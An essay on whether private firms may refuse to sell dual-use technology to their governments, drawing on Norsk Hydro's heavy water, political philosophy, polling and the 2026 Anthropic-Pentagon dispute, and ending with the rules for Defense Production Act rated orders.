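# When a private firm may refuse to sell dual-use technology to its government

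## What a refusal is and how to judge one

In January 1940 the German chemical cartel IG Farben offered to buy the whole heavy-water stock of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian company and then the only one in the world producing the substance by the kilogram. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) recounts that Norsk Hydro asked what the heavy water was for and refused to sell after IG Farben avoided the question.

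A refusal is a firm's decision not to sell, develop or hand over a technology that a government wants. Most refusals go unnoticed because the government buys from someone else. They become a public issue when the technology matters for war or an epidemic and few firms, perhaps only one, can supply it. The firm's freedom to choose its customers then conflicts with the government's duty to protect its population. Germany, as a foreign buyer, could only ask Norsk Hydro to sell until its army occupied Norway in the spring of 1940. A firm's own government is in a stronger position from the start, because it makes the laws the firm operates under and may also be its largest customer.

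### Dual-use technology

Dual-use technology is a product or know-how with both a civilian use and a military or weapons use. The term comes up mostly in export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the EAR are the US export rules), defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition is similar and expressly includes software. EUR-Lex, the Union's legal portal, summarises the Union's list of controlled items, which runs from nuclear materials and lasers to computers and marine equipment. *Definition of dual-use items*, on the Luxembourg government's portal Guichet.lu, gives examples such as an Ebola strain that serves medical research and could serve as a weapon, a bulk industrial chemical that could go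 into chemical weapons, and a machine tool that a nuclear plant could use. Another example is heavy water, which, according to BNP Paribas's *Jacques Allier, banker in the 'secret war'*, Norsk Hydro was making for cancer research laboratories before physicists showed in 1939 that it could help to release atomic energy.

Vaccines are a borderline case of dual-use technology, since a government usually wants them for public health rather than war. They belong with the other cases because they involve the same kind of dispute, in which a firm owns a commercial product and a government says it urgently needs that product for a public purpose.

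In export control, unlike in a refusal, the firm wants to sell and the state holds it back. The rules still help explain what a refusing firm is doing, because an EU exporter applying for a licence must tell the authorities who the end user is and what the end use will be. Norsk Hydro asked IG Farben the same questions, though no statute required it to. Much of the argument over refusals is about whether a private firm is entitled to ask them when the buyer is its own elected government.

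Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) argue in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* that the label "dual-use" can describe a technology and help a regulator draw up a list, but cannot settle whether a given use is right. They say that judging a use requires knowing who will use the technology, for what, and with what effect on whom. The label can suggest that civilian uses are good and military uses bad. The earliest use of the term they found, from 1993, contrasted weapons of mass destruction with "legitimate applications", and later writers built the contrast into the definition, so that a dual-use technology became one with a good primary purpose and a bad secondary one. One of their examples of a military use is a quantum brain scanner that checks soldiers for blast injuries, which few people would want to withhold.

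A firm cannot justify a refusal just by saying that the customer is an army, nor can a government dismiss the refusal just because the product is an ordinary commercial good.

Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, says that a dual-use problem arises when someone is considering a project that will create or spread knowledge that could serve good and bad ends, and the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether the person may go ahead. One common reply, which Douglas calls scientific isolationism, is that scientists may make their decisions without weighing the likely uses of that knowledge. A firm could likewise fill any lawful order and leave the use to the buyer. A firm that refuses has rejected that position, so it owes some explanation of which uses it fears and how likely they are.

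### Four ways of saying no

The bluntest refusal is not to sell. Tuccille (2026), in *The Federal Government's Crusade Against Anthropic Raises First Amendment Concerns*, an opinion piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, gives two American examples. Barrett Firearms has for years declined to sell to public agencies in places where civilians may not own its large-bore guns. Home Depot, the hardware chain, long avoided federal business because it did not want the paperwork required of federal contractors. It dropped the policy after a public backlash during the Iraq War, without any legal order. Barrett was making a political point about its civilian customers and Home Depot was saving itself trouble. Neither objected to what the government would do with the goods, so not every refusal rests on conscience.

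A firm may also decline to develop a technology. This is harder for a government to overcome, because an official can order existing goods much more easily than make unwilling engineers invent something. It is also harder to judge, since nobody yet knows exactly what is being withheld. Some quantum physicists have taken this position as individuals. Their group, Disarm Quantum, has published a manifesto rejecting any military application of its signatories' research. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens discuss the manifesto and reply with the example of the brain scanner. A refusal to develop anything for a whole class of customer will inevitably rule out some uses that the refuser would have been glad to support.

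In a conditional sale, the contract forbids the buyer certain uses of the product, and each term that rules out a named use is a use restriction. Anthropic, the AI company in the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, sold on these terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described the company's usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A use restriction can also be a technical barrier built into the product, which gives a buyer much more reason to worry because it might stop the product working in the middle of an operation.

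Last, a firm may hold out for better terms. It is willing to sell and to allow every use, but it wants more money or an indemnity, which is a promise by the government to cover legal claims the product may cause. To outsiders this can look just like a refusal on principle, and the firm has a strong incentive to present it as one.

Bargaining, conditional sales and flat refusals differ in what the government would have to change for the firm to agree. If the firm wants money or legal cover, it is bargaining. If it wants the government to give up one use, it is offering a conditional sale. If nothing would change its mind, or only a different buyer would, the refusal is flat. Norsk Hydro was hardly holding out for a better price, since it lent the same heavy water to France free of charge two months later. Mixed cases are fairly common, though, and a firm's stated reason is weak evidence by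 itself. Its response when someone offered to meet its demand is better evidence.

### What a state can do about it

A government can respond to a refusal in five ways. The mildest is to buy elsewhere, which costs the firm one sale. This works whenever another supplier can deliver a good enough substitute in time. It fails against a sole supplier, a firm that no other can replace in time, so the number of competent suppliers matters a great deal when judging a refusal.

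Negotiation is useful when a firm wants money, an indemnity or a use restriction, but not when it doesn't want to be involved in the business at all.

The government may instead use compelled supply, a legal requirement that a firm accept or fill a paid government order. In the United States the main instrument is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government place a rated order that a firm must normally accept and put ahead of its other work. If the obstacle is a patent, the government may be able to use the invention without the owner's consent, in return for payment.

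Taking over the firm goes further, since the state then controls everything the firm knows and makes, including its future products. Only a takeover could, even in principle, overcome a refusal to develop a technology, and it would still depend on the staff continuing to work there.

Finally, the state may punish the firm, which here means imposing a loss beyond the lost sale, for instance by forbidding other companies to deal with it.

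The most severe American tool of this type is the supply chain risk designation. It is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from covered government systems.

A refusal still stands if the government buys elsewhere or negotiates, but compulsion and takeover cancel it. Punishment lets the firm go on refusing but harms it, and other firms can see the harm. In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), the humanities professor Michele Elam reports that students who hope to found companies now ask whether, if their product displeases the government, it will "simply take it from me or destroy me". The harsher responses can thus also deter people from developing new technology.

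A government that compels a firm to sell also treats it as essential, which contradicts excluding it as a security risk. In the Anthropic case, officials threatened both within days, and the California court took the contradiction as a sign that they did not really fear sabotage.

### Why refusing and punishing are separate questions

"May the firm refuse?" is about the firm's conduct: its reasons, the effects of withholding, and whether any legal order binds it. "May the state punish the refusal?" is about the government's conduct: whether a statute gives it the power, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether it acted for a permitted reason. The answers can come apart in either direction. A firm that withholds a useful product out of spite may behave badly and break no law, and the government's proper remedy may then be an order to supply, with payment. Conversely, a firm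 may be fully entitled to refuse and still have no complaint when the government takes its business elsewhere. (Once a valid order binds the firm, a penalty for ignoring it is ordinary law enforcement.)

People often argue as if deciding who should control the military use of a technology also settled whether the government may punish a company for seeking restrictions. Amy Zegart, a Hoover Institution scholar who contributed to the same Stanford collection, compares a use restriction on military AI to the maker of an F-35 component demanding a veto over how the aircraft flies in war. This is a serious argument about who should decide. If it succeeds, it shows that the government should not sign such a contract, but not that it may ruin a company for proposing one. Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology and medicine, holds both that private companies should not determine military strategy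 and that the government should not threaten a company's existence over its values.

It is hard to tell whether a government is declining to buy from a firm or punishing it, and two American courts drew the line differently in 2026. The California court accepted that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". But it ruled against the wider measures because it found that officials had imposed them in retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. One of these measures banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a separate statute. The majority held that the department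 had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the department considered essential, rather than on the company's opinions.

The rulings differ in how far the measure reached and in what the judges took the reason for it to be. A measure looks like a buyer's choice if it affects only the government's own purchasing, but like a penalty if it also affects the firm's dealings with third parties. Even the narrower kind is open to challenge. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the model, without attaching a damaging label to its maker (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

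### The test cases and the questions

Most real refusals involve several difficulties at once, so it helps to look at cases in which one dominates. The law forbids biological weapons, so a firm that refuses to help make them is in agreement with the law. The 1990 dispute over a nerve-gas ingredient concerned a use that was lawful but that a firm could still find objectionable. With pandemic vaccines, the harm comes from withholding, and people may die because a firm refused or took too long to agree. Nuclear technology raises the problem of decisive force in private hands, where the worry is less about what the state will do with the product than about a company's power to deny it. With military AI, the main difficulty is the conditional sale, in which a firm will sell only if the government accepts its terms. Each case can still involve other difficulties. For example, a vaccine maker may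 also be bargaining over an indemnity, and a nuclear supplier may be the only one.

Someone judging a particular refusal has seven questions to work through:

1. Who should decide how the technology is used: the firm, the government or someone else?
2. What can the law force the firm to do, and what does it leave to the firm's choice?
3. Is the use that the government has in mind lawful?
4. What are the firm's reasons, and does its conduct bear them out?
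5. Who is harmed if the firm withholds the technology, and who else could supply it in time?
6. Does the refusal give the firm power over the state?
7. Would limits on use meet the firm's objection without a refusal?

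## Who should decide: the arguments for and against the firm

Arguments about refusals tend to conflate two decisions: what a government does with a technology once it has it, and whether a particular firm helps. Hardly anyone wants a company to make the first decision. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, notes that Anthropic itself would leave strategic decisions about war to governments. The disagreement is over the second decision, and over how far a firm can make it without taking over part of the first.

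People who think the firm should decide cite its property rights, the consciences of its people, and the danger of a state that no supplier can refuse. People who think the government should decide cite its democratic authority, the voters' power to remove it, and the firm's obligations to the public.

### Property and free exchange

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the property argument its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On Nozick's entitlement theory, a person holds a thing justly if its history is just: the person acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, received it by a fair transfer from its owner, or got it as redress for an unjust taking. If a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, Nozick sees no injustice in Chamberlain ending up far richer than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's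 *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes Nozick's account of owning a thing X as "the right to determine what shall be done with X". Applied to a refusal, the argument is:

1. A firm's owners are entitled to its products and know-how if they created them or obtained them by voluntary exchange.
2. Entitlement to a thing includes the choice of whether to sell it, to whom and on what terms.
3. Nobody, including a government, may override that choice just because other people would benefit.
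4. So the firm may refuse, and the government may not force it to sell.

These premises apply whatever the firm's reasons for refusing. They give the same protection to a pacifist, a firm waiting for a higher price, and Home Depot, which avoided federal contracts to save itself paperwork. The Argument's *Anthropic and the right to say no*, a magazine essay, defends this breadth. It argues that if companies deserve protection only when their positions are correct, whoever holds power gets to decide which positions are correct. It suggests that pressure could next fall on a drug company that will not supply drugs for executions, or on hotels that will not house immigration agents.

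One objection to the property argument is that the government may need the technology to keep people alive. Nozick allowed that rights might give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but he did not explain how much harm that takes or why rights should win in every lesser case. The encyclopedia entry counts this as a gap in the theory. He even thought that a medical researcher who discovered a treatment could withhold it without wronging anyone, a view that disputes over pandemic vaccines make harder to defend. Anyone who relies on the property argument in an emergency therefore has to say how much harm would override the firm's rights.

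A second objection is that a government which compels a sale also pays for it. Legal theorists distinguish two ways of protecting an owner's claim. Under a property rule, the owner can refuse at any price. Under a liability rule, others may use the thing without consent as long as they compensate the owner for the loss. When Nozick explained how a minimal state could arise, he treated rights as if only a liability rule protected them. In his later chapter on economic justice, he returned to the property rule, under which payment does not excuse the interference.

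If a government forces a firm to sell at a fair price, it does the firm no wrong on the liability reading and a serious wrong on the property reading. The liability reading seems right for a firm that objected only to the price, because a fair price leaves it little to complain about. It fails for a firm that objects to the use, because money does not undo the firm's part in something it thinks wrong. So although the property argument covers refusals made for profit, those are the refusals a government can most easily override without lasting injury to anyone.

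John Rawls, whose theory of justice Nozick was attacking, gave a third reply. People acquire their holdings under public rules, Rawls wrote, knowing that the state will tax and restrict them in certain ways. A just system involves "no unannounced and unpredictable interferences". On this view, a company that grew up under a statute allowing compulsory orders never had an absolute right to refuse them, but it could object if an official invented such a power after it had built the product. Eric Mack, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, answers that a government pursuing economic goals has to keep adjusting its rules as circumstances change, so some of its interferences will always be unexpected. That is a fair objection to Rawls's wider programme, but it doesn't remove the difference between a published law and an improvised demand.

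Patents weaken the property argument further. A government that wants a dual-use technology often wants an invention or a method rather than a stock of goods. Lehto (2026) notes in *A Point So Fundamental* that libertarians still disagree about whether their theory supports intellectual property. Because a patent exists only by statute, it is much easier to argue that the legislature may limit it than that the legislature may seize a firm's goods.

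The property argument is stronger when the government tries to ruin a firm that won't sell on its terms. Dean Ball, who was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, told the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the Defense Department had in effect threatened to destroy Anthropic unless it did business on terms that the government alone had set. Ball called this "a kind of usurpation of private property". His complaint depends only on the idea that a state should not destroy a business for declining an offer, which is much weaker than Nozick's whole theory or an absolute right to refuse a lawful order.

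### Conscience and complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for helping with a wrong that someone else commits. An argument from conscience starts there and, unlike the property argument, depends entirely on why the firm refuses:

1. Knowingly helping with a serious wrong is itself wrong, even if another person carries it out.
2. Supplying a technology for a particular use can be help of this kind.
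3. The state should not force people to do what they have good grounds to think seriously wrong, unless its own reason is very strong.
4. So a firm with good grounds to think that the government's intended use is seriously wrong may refuse to supply it for that use.

Rawls discussed the third premise in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as conscientious refusal, meaning refusal to obey a legal order on grounds of conscience. Civil disobedience is meant to change the majority's mind, whereas a conscientious refuser may only want to avoid taking part in a wrong. Rawls's main example was military service, and he gave particular weight to refusals based on principles other citizens can share, such as the limits on how a state may wage war. A firm therefore has a stronger case if it cites the laws of war than if it cites its founder's personal beliefs.

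Suppliers often reason that their help makes no difference because a competitor will step in. The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejected this excuse in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if the result would have been the same without them. One of his central cases is the firebombing of Dresden, in which no single aircrew made much difference to the destruction. If he is right, the firm does not need to show that its refusal will prevent anything. Bernard Williams raised the same difficulty for an individual with his example of a chemist who must decide whether to take a job in chemical weapons research that someone else would otherwise do.

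Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that how much blame a helper bears depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the help contributes to it, how far the helper knew and chose what they were doing, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They also accept that a complicit act can be the right choice overall, for instance when refusing would leave victims worse off.

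Their scale helps answer the common objection that conscience would excuse nearly everyone who sells anything to an army. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that nobody asks the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve its flight path, or the baker who supplies the mess hall to approve the rules of engagement. The baker's bread contributes almost nothing to any particular killing, and the army would eat in any case. A supplier of targeting software is more closely involved because, as IHRB observes, an AI system that helps to prioritise targets becomes part of the chain leading to military action, even if a person makes the final decision. The mechanic falls somewhere in between. Leamer's comparison shows that most suppliers have a weak claim of conscience, but it doesn't show that all of them do.

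Lepora and Goodin's account also weakens a firm's case for resisting a legal order. An order reduces the firm's choice, and with it the firm's share of the blame, so a firm that supplies under compulsion is less complicit than one that volunteers. The usual reply is that orders do not remove all responsibility, for firms or for soldiers. Making people act against their convictions is also a separate harm, whoever bears the blame. Both replies seem right to me only when the wrong is grave and the firm's part in it is direct. If the firm's contribution is minor or remote, it should probably comply with an order that includes payment.

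The argument from conscience justifies less than the property argument. It does not justify holding out for a higher price, and it applies only to uses the firm believes are wrong. It therefore supports restricting how the government uses the technology, but it supports refusing to sell at all only if the firm cannot separate those uses from the rest or has good reason to think the government will ignore any restriction it signs.

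Arnet (2026), in *Claude vs. The Pentagon*, asks how much a person should be willing to sacrifice to act rightly, and notes that many philosophers think moral reasons override all others. A firm's willingness to accept losses is decent evidence that its refusal is sincere, though the evidence is weaker for a firm as rich as Anthropic. Arnet also mentions the company's partnership with Palantir, a major supplier of surveillance software, which makes its record less clean. More broadly, Arnet argues that if suppliers suffer heavy losses every time they act on principle, society has set up its incentives badly. A government that punishes suppliers for their scruples will, over the years, end up buying from unscrupulous ones.

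### Whether a company can have a conscience

The argument so far has assumed that a firm, like a person, can be complicit. Peter French defended that assumption in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company's offices, procedures and policies form an internal decision structure, which turns the acts of individual employees into a decision the company makes for its own reasons. On this view, the company itself can intend something and so be responsible for it.

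Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), explain how a group's view can differ from the views of most of its members. Suppose three directors agree that the firm will refuse a contract only if a certain use is both likely and seriously wrong. The first director thinks it is both, the second thinks it likely but not wrong, and the third thinks it wrong but not likely. There is therefore a majority for each condition. If the firm acts on these majority judgments, it refuses the contract, although two of the three directors would have signed it. List and Pettit conclude that organised groups can be real agents and can bear responsibility, but not that they have the rights of human beings, since a group's rights should depend on the interests of the people it affects.

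The US Supreme Court used a more modest argument, which did not need a theory of corporate minds, in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014). The owners of a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to a rule that made employee health plans cover certain contraceptives. By five votes to four, the court held that closely held companies, meaning those that a few people own, could claim protection under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, because protecting the company protected the people who owned and controlled it. This reasoning works best for a family business with a shared faith and is much weaker for a large company with thousands of shareholders who agree about very little. The statute also covers only religious belief, so it does not protect a secular objection to a weapon.

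A large company's ethical position may be one executive's opinion. IHRB supports Anthropic's stand but criticises the company for presenting its ethics as the values of its leaders, particularly its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The institute recommends a public human rights policy built on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for the harm their operations may cause and deal with it. Dobrygowski (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, is more suspicious of the industry and thinks Anthropic's commitment to safety is more complicated than its public image suggests.

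Outsiders can partly test whether a company holds the view it gives for refusing. A written policy is good evidence if it predates the dispute, went through the firm's normal procedures and applies to every customer. Support from employees is also good evidence. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. A refusal first raised during a price negotiation is much less credible.

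### Refusal as a check on the state

The next argument for letting suppliers refuse concerns the public's safety more than the firm's rights. Governments sometimes abuse their powers, and courts and legislatures often respond late. Officials usually need help from other people, including suppliers, to commit abuses. If those people are free to refuse, abuse becomes slower, more expensive and harder to hide.

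Ball illustrates the argument with domestic surveillance. Many phone apps sell their users' location data, and US agencies can lawfully buy it along with other commercial records, which much of national security law doesn't count as surveillance. Most Americans have been protected because analysing the data takes people's time, so agencies did it only for important targets. Ball argues that AI removes this limit by giving an agency the equivalent of millions of extra analysts, and that Congress has not updated the law. A supplier's use restriction could fill the gap until it does. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such a restriction because it would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

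A company that can block an abuse can also block a legitimate operation, and unlike a judge, it does not have to give reasons. Its judgement may also follow its commercial interests. Supporters of the firm can answer that a refusal rarely blocks the government outright. The government can go to another supplier, or ask the legislature for a new power, and in doing so it has to explain itself.

Whether the firm should decide depends on the number of suppliers. When there are many, a single refusal is harmless and achieves little. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks collapsed. When there is only one supplier, its refusal constrains the state, but leaving the decision to a company is also most dangerous then. According to Ball, Anthropic for a time had the only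 large language model available on classified systems, which put it closer to this position than most contractors ever get. Ben Thompson's argument that no government will tolerate a private power rivalling its own applies to the most extreme cases, for which nuclear technology is the better test.

The need to check government power is therefore a rather weak defence of refusal in general. It works best when the firm explains its refusal in public and aims it at a specific abuse that the law has failed to address. A refusal meant to win a better price slows good and bad policies alike.

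### Democratic authority

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, has put the case for the state most forcefully. Wiblin reports Luckey's two questions: whether Americans believe in democracy, and whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. In Angelo's account, Luckey says that companies which go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with want a "corporatocracy", and that executives would end up with de facto control of American foreign policy. Set out in steps, the argument is:

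1. In a democracy, elected leaders have the authority to decide defence policy.
2. A firm that refuses to supply the military, or sets conditions on how it uses a product, takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Nobody elected the firm.
4. So the firm should supply what the government asks for and leave its use to elected leaders.

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) offers a philosophical basis for the first premise. People disagree about justice, and each person's judgement is fallible and biased towards their own interests. A democratic vote gives everyone an equal say in a way that everyone can see. Anyone who defies the result treats their own judgement as superior to their fellow citizens', so people have a reason to obey even laws they think mistaken. Christiano argues that a majority loses this authority when it denies some citizens their equal standing, for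 example by taking away their basic liberties.

Luckey supports the second premise with a good example. Even a term that forbids targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the supplier has a say in those judgements, it has a say in how the country fights. Wiblin concedes that this is a real problem and may be a reasonable ground for the government to end the contract and find a supplier that is easier to work with.

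Wiblin's main reply is that "believe in democracy" covers two different claims. The first is that the public should choose its leaders and those leaders should make decisions about national security. The second is that private people must provide their labour and products for any purpose the government demands, on terms the government alone sets. He argues that democracy requires only the first, and thinks such compulsion is more typical of China or North Korea. The reply defeats Luckey's second premise when a firm refuses outright and other suppliers exist, because the firm then doesn't decide how the army fights. The premise keeps some force when a firm sells with conditions, and much more when it is the only supplier.

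Luckey also moves quickly between the government's power to forbid sales and its power to compel them. He says the US government tells him to whom he "can and cannot sell", which describes export control. A ban on arming a foreign army leaves a company free to do other work. An order to supply takes that freedom away, so one can accept export control without accepting compelled sales.

Still, Wiblin's reply is incomplete, because democracy may permit compelled supply even if it doesn't require it. Democratic states make people pay taxes and sit on juries, and many have conscripted soldiers. If a legislature may conscript soldiers, it is hard to see why it may never order a company to sell.

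Christiano's theory helps show why it matters who gives the order. Citizens have an equal say in a statute through the representatives they elect, and the statute binds every firm in the same position. A company executive who ignores it puts a private judgement above everyone else's. An official who issues an order without statutory authority does much the same, by enforcing a personal view of what the country needs that the legislature has not agreed to. The democratic argument is therefore much stronger for a law compelling supply than for an official's demand without statutory authority. An order under a statute falls between the two, with only as much authority as the legislature delegated. Even Leamer, writing against Anthropic, says that the debate over AI in war belongs in Congress, the executive branch and the public square.

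The argument has a further problem when used against restrictions in an existing contract. Ball recounts that the Biden administration accepted Anthropic's limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2024, and that the Trump administration renewed them in the summer of 2025, so two elected governments had agreed to the terms. A later official was free to want different terms, but the company did not usurp the government's authority by holding it to a contract it had signed.

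Accepting a government's authority does not mean approving of its decisions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused people of hypocrisy for opposing government control of AI after having wanted it. Wiblin answers by comparing this to zoning, where a person can believe that cities should decide what gets built and still object to a mayor who blocks all new housing.

### What the public thinks

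Wiblin also argues that the public wants companies to be able to impose these limits. He cites a poll of 1,563 adult US citizens by The Economist/YouGov (2026), taken between March 6 and 9 with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Asked which statement came closest to their view, 25% chose letting the US military use AI tools "any way it wants", 44% chose letting AI companies "restrict how their AI tools are used" by the military, and 32% were not sure (the figures add up to more than 100% because of rounding).

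The wording probably helped the companies, because "any way it wants" sounds more reckless than the Pentagon's actual request for all lawful uses. But two other surveys with different wording also found more support for the companies than for the military. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found that 42% of voters would let a company decide regardless of what the military wants, 23% preferred a compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agrees. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that 53% favoured letting companies restrict use and 29% favoured requiring full military access. However, 56% of the respondents had heard little or nothing about the issue.

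Opinion also differs by party. YouGov (2026) reports that Democrats backed the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans backed the military by 47% to 24%. Some respondents may have been judging the Trump administration or Anthropic, and the pattern might reverse under a different president.

These numbers are evidence against the charge that Anthropic was defying the popular will, at least in March 2026, but they don't show that a company has the authority to decide. Luckey could reply that in a representative democracy voters act through the people they elect, and that no one would let a poll overturn a statute. The Economist/YouGov question didn't mention compulsion or punishment, so it doesn't show whether people who favour restrictions would let a government override them in an emergency.

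### Accountability

Leamer's case differs slightly from Luckey's. Elected leaders and the civilians they appoint bear responsibility for the use of force, he writes, and "They answer to voters. Private contractors do not." The argument is that decisions about lethal force will sometimes be wrong, so the public should be able to remove the people who make them. The government should therefore decide, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive.

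Ordinary shareholders may not be able to remove the chief executive either. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) reports that four trustees elect most of the company's board, and that one of them runs a leading national security think tank. This kind of structure can protect a company's principles from investors who care only about profit, but it could also let a few unelected people decide whether an army gets a technology.

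Elections, however, give voters only imprecise control over how a government uses technology. Voters choose between parties on the economy, immigration and everything else at once, and they cannot punish a classified use that they never hear about. The foreigners the weapons are used against have no vote. Companies are also under some control, since they have to obey the law, which the legislature can change, and they can lose customers and staff. A company that refuses publicly can even help voters hold the government to account by revealing what the government asked for.

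The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easy they are to correct. If a company wrongly refuses to sell, the government can usually buy elsewhere or pass a law. If a supplier switched off a product during a battle, nobody could undo the damage. Accountability is therefore a strong reason not to let a firm control a technology after delivery, but a weak reason to deny it the choice of whether to sell. Wiblin says that Anthropic's contract did not allow it to cut the military off suddenly, even if it strongly objected to a use. If so, the most serious version of Leamer's worry did not apply to Anthropic.

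### The firm's debt to the public

The last argument for the state is that the firm did not succeed alone. It may have relied on publicly funded research and government contracts, and it certainly relied on courts, patents and military protection. People who accept the benefits of a common scheme owe the others a fair share in return when they need it. The firm should therefore supply its technology when the country's defence requires it.

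Leamer describes a pact in which industry provides the tools and elected leaders decide how to use them. He cites Ford, which built B-24 bombers at Willow Run during the Second World War and did not ask to review the targets. He adds that Anthropic itself sought a Pentagon contract reportedly worth about $200 million. Ford's example shows that a company can serve its government without conditions, but not that it was obliged to. Anthropic's contract, as Ball describes it, contained the restrictions from the start, so taking the money did not commit the company to dropping them.

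A broader objection is that the debt covers too much. Every business uses the courts and is protected by the army, so if that created a duty to supply, no firm could refuse the government anything. Most people would say that firms repay this general debt through taxes. Nozick went further and denied that anyone can put people in debt by giving them benefits they never asked for.

The firm's obligation is much more definite when public money paid for the technology. Even then, the terms of the funding agreement matter. A government that pays for research can ask in advance for a right to buy the results, and the firm can then accept or refuse the money. Rawls's public rules exist to prevent surprises such as a firm discovering the obligation years later.

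The public also gains from companies that keep some distance from the government. When Ball worked in the White House, foreign officials sometimes told him that the United States was an unreliable partner because its policies swing with each election. He would tell them to think of Microsoft as their partner instead, because it is more stable. Ball says foreign buyers distrust large Chinese technology companies partly because everyone regards them as assets of the Chinese military. If the American government treated its own suppliers as permanently obligated to it, foreign customers would have a similar reason to distrust them.

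## What the law lets a firm refuse and what a state can compel

By default, American law lets a private firm refuse to sell to the government. A government contract requires both parties' consent, and no statute gives private companies a general duty to sell to the state, so a company that ignores a federal call for bids breaks no law. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court recognised a trader's freedom to choose the parties it deals with, as long as it is not trying to create or keep a monopoly. Railways and a few other trades must serve all comers, but manufacturing is not one of them.

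The government needs a specific power to override a refusal, and in the United States that power nearly always comes from a statute. Several such statutes exist, and they work fairly well for goods and patents but poorly for skills and unwritten knowledge.

### A rated order from receipt to delivery

The main statute is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Title I authorises rated orders for whatever contracts the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act defines national defense broadly to include military production, energy, space, the protection of critical infrastructure and preparation for emergencies, which is why officials could use the Act for vaccines. Presidents have delegated the power by executive order to six departments, each for its own field, and the Commerce Department is responsible for most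 industrial goods. Commerce lets the Defense Department and a few other agencies place orders under its rules.

Under those rules, an order is rated only if it includes a priority rating, a definite delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the order is for national defense use and that the recipient must follow the regulations. The rating is either DO or DX. DX is for programmes that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense has approved as the most urgent. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over the firm's unrated orders.

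The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) gives a firm fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, and requires a firm that rejects an order to give its reasons in writing. An order for emergency preparedness can set a limit as short as six hours if the disaster has already happened, or twelve if it is imminent. For energy supplies, the parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations allows two days.

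According to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a firm must accept every rated order and fill it regardless of its other orders, unless an exception applies. It may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, or set different terms, so it receives no premium for the disruption.

A firm must sometimes refuse an order. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, it may not accept a delivery date it cannot meet, and it must offer the earliest date it can. It also may not accept a DO order that would delay a rated order it has already accepted, or a DX order that would delay an earlier DX order. A conflict with commercial work is not grounds for refusal. These rules keep firms from promising deliveries they can't make, but they don't let a firm refuse an order because it is reluctant to supply the government.

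The firm has a real choice only on a short list of optional grounds. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, and provided the firm does not discriminate among customers, it may reject a rated order if:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet the firm's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item the firm does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- the firm makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
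- the buyer is a private contractor that makes the item itself;
- accepting would break another rule or order that Commerce has issued under the Act.

An objection to what the buyer will do with the goods is not a listed ground for refusal. In 1990, makers of thionyl chloride, a nerve-gas ingredient, cited policies against selling for weapons. A firm with such a policy has to present it as one of its terms of sale or argue that it does not supply the item.

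Once a firm accepts a rated order, it must reschedule other work as needed and pass the rating on to its suppliers. A small parts maker that has never dealt with the government can therefore receive a rated order because of a customer's contract.

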